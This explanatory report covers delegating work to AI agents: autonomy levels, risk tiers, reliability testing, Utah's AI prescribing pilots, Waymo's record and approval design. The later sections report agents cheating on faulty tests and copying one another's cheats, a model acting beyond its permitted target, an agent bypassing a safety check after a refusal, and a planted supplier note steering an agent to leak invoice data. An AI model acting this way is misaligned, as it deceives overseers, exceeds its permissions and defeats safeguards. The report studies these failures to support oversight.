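1. As an operator, the user plans and does the research, and the agent summarises a report or suggests a search when asked.
2. As a collaborator, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time.
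3. As a consultant, the user gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and does the work. The user can pause it but may not be able to take over.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs permission in specified risky situations.
5. As an observer, the user can only monitor.

The example supports their main claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A highly capable agent may have to ask before every action, while a weak one may safely run unsupervised on a simple job. Feng and colleagues don't say which tasks belong at which level, though they consider the operator role well suited to high-stakes expert work. Risk-tiering schemes can help assign tasks to levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which covers agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance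 at the higher ones.

These roles belong to whoever makes the request, who may not be the right person to supervise. At Dayos, an employee requests access to a system, but an engineer is the person able to judge the request. A deployer that uses the five levels has to specify whose role they describe.

The schemes can also classify the same task differently. Take a clearly specified change to an employee's permissions, where an error would be serious. Dayos leaves it to people. In the MIT CISR matrix it is a consequential decision, so an agent may make the change within set limits while people monitor. Under Bara's rules it goes into Tier 2 if the work is easy to check and the AI has an established record, so a person reviews each change before it takes effect. If the AI is unproven, the task is AI-restricted. The stakes are high under all three schemes, but the schemes differ on how far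 clear instructions, easy checking and a good record can make up for that.

### The older engineering model

Safety engineers have long used tiers for dangerous machinery. IEC 61508, a 1998 international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which limits how often a safety function may fail. For a function that operates only occasionally, SIL 1 allows a dangerous failure rate between one in 10 and one in 100 demands (the times the function is needed), and each further level is ten times stricter. If the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once a year and the operator will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years, the shut-off system may fail no more than once in 5,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 3.

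ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to life-threatening or fatal injury), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability (whether drivers could avoid the harm). A hazard with the worst rating on all three gets the strictest level, ASIL D. A steering failure at speed might get this level because it can kill, can happen on any fast road, and leaves most drivers unable to respond. Improving any one rating by one class lowers the requirement by one level.

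Controllability resembles Dayos's question about whether a person can realistically review the work. But for higher risks, the engineering standards require stronger evidence that the machine is reliable, whereas Dayos and Bara mainly add human supervision. A company with poor evidence of reliability has little choice but to rely on supervision, which helps only if the supervisor notices errors.

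Several assumptions behind these standards fail for general-purpose AI. Engineers using ISO 26262 begin by defining the item and its functions, then list what could go wrong. A braking system has a short list of functions, but a deployer can give a general-purpose agent a new function by typing a sentence. The standards also separate random hardware faults, which have measurable rates, from design faults, which careful development should prevent. But a language model can give a wrong answer without a broken component or a faulty line of code. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misreads a scene in low sun.

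Exposure ratings assume that dangerous conditions arise by chance, as icy roads do, but attackers deliberately look for faults to exploit. Controllability ratings assume that the driver will notice a fault. Drivers can easily tell when a car pulls to the left, but someone reading a report may not notice a plausible false figure. Finally, engineers assess a particular version of a product, whereas a supplier may replace the model behind an agent while the deployer is using it. Hazard ratings are still useful for a narrow agent with fixed tools, but because of these problems they give no basis for assigning one safety level to a general-purpose model across all its uses.

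### Can a matrix rank risks correctly?

Tables that turn ratings into tiers closely resemble the risk matrix, which maps ratings of likelihood and severity to a priority level. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, pointed out that little research had tested whether these matrices improve decisions, though they were widely used in fields from terrorism analysis to highway construction. Cox also showed mathematically that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

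Suppose a company calls an error rate "high" if it is at least 1 per cent, and a loss "high" if it is at least $10,000. A task is red if both are high, amber if only one is, and green if neither is.

| Task | Error rate | Loss per error | Rating | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a price list | 1.0% (high) | $10,000 (high) | Red | $100 |
| Approving a large contract | 0.9% (low) | $500,000 (high) | Amber | $4,500 |

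The matrix ranks the price list as the greater risk, though its expected loss is 45 times smaller. This happens because the two tasks' error rates are nearly equal but fall in different categories, while their losses per error differ fifty-fold but fall in the same one. Adding categories makes such mistakes smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

The ranking can even be worse than a random one if severe errors are less likely than mild ones, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of Cox's proof. For example, likelihood and severity might each be scored from 0 to 1, with scores below 0.5 counted as low and the size of a risk measured by the product of its two scores. A risk scored 0.40 and 0.35 is low on both scales, so it is green, and its size is 0.14. A risk scored 0.65 and 0.10 is low on only one, so it is amber, but its size is only 0.065. If every risk's two scores add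 up to 0.75, every green risk is larger than every amber one. This pattern could easily arise in delegation, where an agent may often make small slips and only rarely cause a disaster.

When scores are multiplied, the ranking of tasks can also depend on whether a high score means high or low risk. A review of 30 papers that promote risk matrices found no standard for this, according to a summary by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Suppose scores run from 1 to 3, and 3 is the worst. A task that scores 3 for likelihood and 1 for severity has a product of 3, and a task that scores 2 for both has a product of 4, so the second task ranks as riskier. If 1 is the worst score instead, the first task scores 1 and 3, and the second still scores 2 for both. The products are still 3 and 4, but a lower product now means more risk, so the first task ranks as riskier.

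Defenders reply that matrices are simple and transparent and need little data, so people will use them. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* describes this argument but rejects it, because a matrix can hide differences of several orders of magnitude. Public health researchers found some support for the defence when they compared a matrix with real data on infections from blood transfusions, where the more severe infections tend to be rarer. They confirmed Cox's concern but found that it had limited practical effect in that case, and recommended using matrices to inform decisions but not to dictate them.

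Defenders of risk matrices are right that a company rarely has good loss figures before it starts delegating. A matrix will usually separate password resets from security changes. It is least reliable near its boundaries and for very large losses, so a company should estimate actual numbers for tasks near a boundary and set a maximum loss above which a task can't enter the permissive tier, whatever its error rate. That limit would have kept the contract in the example out of the permissive tier.

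### Utah's prescribing pilot

A task can also move between tiers on a schedule. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which its app can issue a patient's first acne prescription after asking for a medical history and scanning the patient's face. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app may prescribe only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. The state has relaxed some of its rules for 12 months, and *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) specifies that this is not an endorsement.

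Physician oversight loosens in three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's announcement. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews all cases afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians review a 10 per cent sample of prescriptions each month and every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

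The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The app's autonomy grows, but the range of actions it can take stays small, so even in the last stage a bad prescription would be for a cream or gel.

In 100 cases, the physicians would almost certainly notice if the app chose badly for one patient in ten, but they would probably miss a fault that affects one in 1,000. Even if the app makes no mistakes in 100 cases, its failure rate could still be about 3 per cent. The physicians may also learn little about particular groups. If only five of the 100 patients have very dark skin, the physicians can't tell whether the app assesses such skin as well as it assesses lighter skin.

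The two published targets are weaker tests than they seem. The app could agree with physicians and still be wrong, and a 95 per cent target allows five disagreements in 100 while counting a missed allergy the same as a different choice of cream. Serious reactions to topical acne treatments are rare, so 100 patients could easily have none even if the app prescribed poorly. Some side effects also take weeks to appear, and patients who join near the end of a four-week stage will barely have started treatment when it ends.

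Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, has larger stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The larger numbers make sense because the pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records that, about three months in, every renewal still needed a clinician's authorisation and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic also rated each disagreement between its system and the clinicians by medical risk, and put none above "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are more informative than an agreement rate alone, but the early results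 rest on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities that ordinary patients might never expose.

Doctors have objected both to the state's decision and to how the state made it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged designs make human review episodic rather than continuous.

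Reviewing every case forever would remove much of the benefit of delegating, so reviewing only a sample is reasonable once a system has a good record. It is harder to notice if the system gets worse. Suppose Nolla's app reaches the last stage and issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, and an update then causes an error in one prescription in 100. A 10 per cent sample has about a one in three chance of missing all ten of that month's errors. The company's announcement, as ABC News reports it, gives conditions for moving to the next stage but none for returning to an earlier one. A rule like Bara's, under which a serious error immediately restores full review, would fill part of that gap. The state could also require full review of the first cases after any change to the model.

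## Testing whether an AI system is reliable enough for a task

In Utah's pilot, a record of good decisions is a reason for less supervision. A deployer that wants to do the same needs to know how often its system will fail at the task. The easiest figure to find is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model solves. That score can differ greatly from the model's success rate on a particular job.

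### Why a benchmark score does not give the failure rate

A benchmark score depends on the mix of problems in the benchmark. Suppose an agent handles 99 per cent of simple refund requests correctly and 70 per cent of disputed ones. If one benchmark request in ten is disputed, the agent scores about 96 per cent. At a company where half the requests are disputed, it would succeed only 84.5 per cent of the time, and its failure rate would be about four times its failure rate on the benchmark.

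Real jobs also include work that benchmarks tend to leave out, because benchmark designers favour problems that a computer can mark. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on work tasks at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

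Success also varies widely between tasks within one company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports figures from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's study of agents inside the company. The agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The 46 per cent figure is therefore a poor predictor of success at either kind of work.

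Some benchmarks also contain mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that 24 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, had errors such as wrong answer keys, so an agent could handle a task correctly and still be marked wrong. A company can avoid many of these problems by testing on its own past cases, as long as it includes the disputed ones and checks that its staff decided them correctly.

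### Average success, repeated success and severity

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or at random. Suppose a tester tries two agents five times on each of 100 types of request, and each agent succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts. Agent A always gets 90 types right and the other ten wrong. Agent B has a 90 per cent chance of success on every attempt, whatever the type.

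| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 90% | 99.999% |
| Success in all five attempts (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |

Pass@5 suits work where someone can recognise a good attempt and discard the rest, as a programmer with dependable tests can. A company can't discard a refund it has already paid, so pass^5 is more informative there. Agent A is also easier to manage, because the company can send the ten troublesome types to its staff. None of these measures shows how severe the failures are.

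Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how consistently AI agents succeed and how severe their failures are, as well as their average success rate. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing, file handling and reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. An AI judge checked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check.

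One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 1 and Agent B 0.64.

Two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. A customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" might get a different result.

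The findings on confidence matter to any company that wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to a person. Newer models' average confidence matched their success rate more closely than older models' did. But on GAIA, the newer models were no better at giving lower confidence to the tasks they had failed, and some of the newest were worse. An agent with this weakness would pass staff many cases that didn't need their review.

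The most recent models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were mild or moderate. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other measures could hide a rare disaster. But their safety score is itself an average. It multiplies the frequency of violations by their severity, so an agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits the mildest kind in 4 per cent.

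The study uses one set-up for each of two benchmarks and includes no models released since mid-2026. Five attempts are also too few to find uncommon failures. An agent that fails a task one time in 20 will pass all five attempts 77 per cent of the time.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends more test runs where results vary or mistakes would do more harm. It keeps the reliability measures separate instead of merging them into one score. It also has testers set minimum results before they start, so that a company eager to launch can't decide afterwards that whatever the agent achieved was good enough. The minimum should depend on how the company will use the agent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

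### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent completes n test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which n runs without a failure would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

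| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | about one in a million |

A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. The company would then need about 470 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound down to 1 per cent.

The rule assumes that the tester counts every run. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 300-run test, but if the company repeats the test 14 times, the chance of at least one clean result is about 50 per cent. The rule also assumes that the runs resemble the real work and are independent of one another. Ten runs on each of 30 invoices are weaker evidence than 300 runs on different invoices, because they don't test kinds of invoice missing from the 30.

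Long jobs need much higher reliability at each step. The agent described earlier, which gets 99 per cent of steps right, would complete 100 independent steps without an error only about 37 per cent of the time. To complete 99 per cent of such jobs, it would have to get 99.99 per cent of steps right, and the company would need about 30,000 single-step trials without an error to support that figure. Testing 300 whole jobs covers the same number of steps without assuming they are independent. That makes whole-job tests better, because a real agent may notice an early error and repair it, or build on it and make several more.

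These numbers limit what can be delegated when a single failure would be catastrophic. An agent at a chemical plant might make 1,000 decisions a day, any of which could cause an explosion. At a failure rate of one in a million, it would cause an explosion about once every three years. Evidence that the rate is even that low would require three million realistic trials without a failure.

Aviation has a stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite as a model for explicit limits on rare failures. Supporting that target using only a record of flights without such an error would require 1,000 aircraft to fly continuously for more than 340 years. Regulators therefore also rely on evidence about the design, and require flight-critical software to run deterministically, so the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. A deployer has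 no equivalent evidence for an agent that can respond differently to the same request.

A separate safeguard can reduce the amount of testing needed. If an agent makes a dangerous decision once in 1,000 times and the safeguard misses one in 1,000 of those, the combined failure rate is one in a million, and 3,000 trials of each without a failure would support that figure. But the two rates can be multiplied only if the agent and the safeguard fail independently, and the AI-written programs in Ron and colleagues' missile-interceptor experiment did not. A mechanical pressure valve is therefore a better safeguard for an AI agent than a second AI agent. Without an independent safeguard, test results alone can't justify letting an agent take an action that could cause a catastrophe.

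### METR's time horizon

METR, whose study of AI-written code changes appeared earlier, publishes the best-known measure of how success falls as tasks get longer, and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way. Both measure the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can run unattended.

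The horizon depends heavily on the success threshold chosen. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Results also varied between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50 per cent horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every task of that length.

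Most companies would want far more than 80 per cent reliability before letting an agent handle customers' money unsupervised. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The latest time-horizon estimates are high but imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at a 50 per cent success rate, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

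METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Results were weaker where the work called for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

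The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can represent different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

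There is also a dispute about how well the measure applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam converts scores on Epoch's index into METR hours instead of using direct measurements, so the direction of the gap is more convincing than its size. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

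METR's human times also come from people new to the project. An experienced employee might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so a company that compares the horizon with its own staff's times would overestimate what the agent can do. The horizon is most useful for ruling tasks out. A company should expect frequent failures on a job that takes people far longer than the agent's 80 per cent horizon, but it still needs to test the agent on any job well inside that horizon.

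### What Waymo's average hides

If people already do a task and make mistakes, a deployer may only need to show that the AI system makes fewer, rather than that its failure rate is tiny. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has an unusually long record for this comparison. It reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune).

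On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

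Both the good record and the ban can be justified. The record counts injury crashes, so a car that enters a closure and hits nobody doesn't affect it. Rare conditions also have almost no effect on an average. Suppose one mile in 100,000 passes through a construction closure, and Waymo's cars are ten times as dangerous there as human drivers. If they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers everywhere else, the overall figure would still round to 82 per cent.

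The record is also short for some driving conditions. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025 and paused them after similar incidents in May, so the record through June includes only about half a year of that service. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that continual changes to Waymo's software and vehicles also make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions.

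Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same place, as the three cars at Burlingame illustrate. By contrast, a human driver who misreads a sign does not cause the next driver to misread it.

The regulator restricted driving in the conditions where the problem occurred, and Waymo's city service continued. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in the five of its 13 operating areas that had them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). One objection is that passengers may switch to human-driven cars, which crash more often on average, though Waymo's overall record doesn't show whether it is safer than people on freeways. To regain permission, the company must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards.

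Other deployers can do the same before an incident by listing the rare conditions in which a failure would do the most harm and testing each one separately. A random sample of past cases won't contain enough examples of these conditions. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 cases, a company would need about three million cases to find 300 examples. The company usually has to create the examples, for instance by writing refund requests from impostors or simulating a failed payment system.

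### Why testing one agent does not predict a group

Tests on single agents can also miss behaviour that appears only when agents see one another's work. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by cheating. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting a new agent for each session and round. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

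Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail that test. The instructions prohibited cheating on the tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task properly. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned its incorrect expected answer.

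In the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, which showed whether the automated check had accepted or rejected each one. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat there, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated, perhaps because the record contained a method that worked. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was marked as accepted, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour,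 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated stayed at 12 per cent.

Both the group setting and a sentence in the team instructions contributed to the cheating. The sentence explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents who received it, with no teammate's work to see, cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents who did not receive it, and who also had no teammate's work to see, cheated in 4 of 68. A company could therefore find part of the problem by testing one agent with the exact instructions agents will receive in service.

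The size of the effect depends on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but by the 3/n rule, 84 cases without cheating are still compatible with a cheating rate as high as about 3.5 per cent. About four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Cheating also faded in some conditions, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the large networks.

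Even so, the experiments show that a deployer can't calculate a group's failure rate by multiplying one agent's rate by the number of agents. The 3/n rule assumes that runs are independent. Contagion breaks that assumption, so 300 runs without a failure by isolated agents provide little evidence about 300 agents that share a record. The company should test the group as it will operate, including cases where the shared record already contains bad work marked as accepted. Vaid also recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes tests hidden from the agents.

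### When to test again

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and working conditions. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task act beyond the target they have permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none. A company that switched to GPT-6 Astra but relied on the old result would have greatly overestimated this risk. Newer models can also do worse than older ones, as some in the Princeton study did at recognising their failures on GAIA.

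IMDA recommends managing changes carefully because small ones can have large effects, especially in complex systems. The acceptance sentence in Vaid's experiments is an example. The table lists suggested tests to repeat after common kinds of change.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, including a supplier's update | The full set, including rare conditions |
| Edited instructions | Rule-keeping tests and a sample of ordinary cases |
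| New tool, wider permissions or a changed data format | Whole jobs that use the tool, and combinations of permissions |
| Another agent or a shared memory | Tests of the whole group |
| New type of customer, place or request | New cases from those conditions |
| A fix after a failure | The full set, plus many variations of the case that failed |

The last row matters because a fix may not work. After the May incidents, Waymo made corrective changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. The Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars continued to enter active construction zones despite the changes.

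A deployer may not know about every change. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, since databases and outside services can change while the agent stays the same. Running a small fixed set of cases every week can reveal a large drop in performance, but it will not detect a rise in failures from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, so the deployer also has to monitor real cases. IMDA advises introducing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously, which limits how many cases a bad update can affect before someone notices.

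Frequent updates make very low failure rates even harder to establish. An agent that handles 1,000 cases a day needs more than eight years to accumulate three million. If its supplier replaces the model twice a year, each version will handle at most about 180,000 cases, and no failures in that many cases supports a failure rate of at most about one in 60,000. The deployer can count earlier versions' records only if it has reason to think the new version fails in the same ways. Running both versions on the same cases and examining every difference gives some evidence of that, but only for the conditions those cases cover.

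## Human approval, and decisions reserved for people

Tests and monitoring will miss some failures, so many deployers also have a person approve an agent's riskiest actions before they take effect. At an approval point, the agent stops, shows a person the proposed action, and waits for an answer. How much safety this adds depends largely on what the person sees and how much time they have.

### Triggers, requests and refusals

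IMDA recommends requiring approval in four situations:

- The stakes are high, as when an agent edits sensitive data or makes a final decision in healthcare.
- The action is irreversible, such as sending a message or making a payment.
- The agent is behaving unusually, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- The user has set a limit of their own, such as a maximum price for purchases.

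A company can write most of these triggers as fixed rules, but to catch unusual behaviour it needs software that knows what is normal.

The Chinese technology company Tencent, one of IMDA's case studies, sets different permission rules for different actions in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without permission. Permission to change files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent. Permanent permission saves time, but a later command may resemble the approved one and do something worse. CodeBuddy therefore requires approval again if a command looks suspicious, even when the developer has already approved its type.

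An approval request may not contain the information a reviewer needs. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps show that sending the file would break the user's rule.

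In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the display matters in cases like this. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, and each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
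| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect for them may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

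Reviewers can do more than approve or reject single actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that let the reviewer edit an action before approving it, and others that ask for one decision on a whole plan. Approving a plan takes less time than approving each step, but the reviewer has to foresee how the agent will carry it out.

Systems also need a procedure for what happens after an action is refused, because the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the riskier actions in place of the user. When it refuses one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach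 without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and prompts a person to decide. If nobody is available, it ends the run.

IMDA likewise recommends refusing by default when no reviewer is available. The company should also put the approval point before the first step that is hard to undo. If the refund agent cancels a subscription and only then asks for approval to pay the refund, a refusal leaves the customer with neither the service nor the money.

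### How much one reviewer can check

If a review takes 30 seconds, one person can check 120 actions an hour. An agent that takes 400 actions an hour leaves 280 of them, or 70 per cent, unreviewed. If the agent has to wait for approval instead, the queue grows by 280 requests an hour, and after an eight-hour day the reviewer is almost 19 hours behind. Keeping up would take four people. Thirty seconds is realistic, since the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study ranged from 16 to 39 seconds.

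Some users switch approval off rather than answer hundreds of prompts in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them.

A better response is to require approval for fewer actions. If only 5 per cent of the 400 actions need it, the reviewer gets 20 requests an hour and can spend three minutes on each. The difficulty is choosing which actions should need approval.

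Users can set standing rules for an AI agent in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven actions. The share was about 20 percentage points lower among people who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

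The rules did little because most postponed the decision. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. The result is limited because Yan recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group after the random assignment, and because many people would welcome some of the unrequested actions. For example, in the group asked about each action individually, 88 per cent agreed to let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Still, asking less often did not make people more careful when the agent did ask.

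An AI model can also do the screening, as in Claude Code's auto mode. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic considers auto mode an improvement for people who would otherwise switch approval off, but not a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

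### How often reviewers accept the AI's mistakes

A reviewer with plenty of time can still accept a wrong answer because of automation bias. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

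The average hides a serious weakness. In 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer. Physicians switched much more often when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer (15 of 23 cases) than when they thought none did (two of 25). These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, deployers shouldn't assume that adding citations helps reviewers catch errors.

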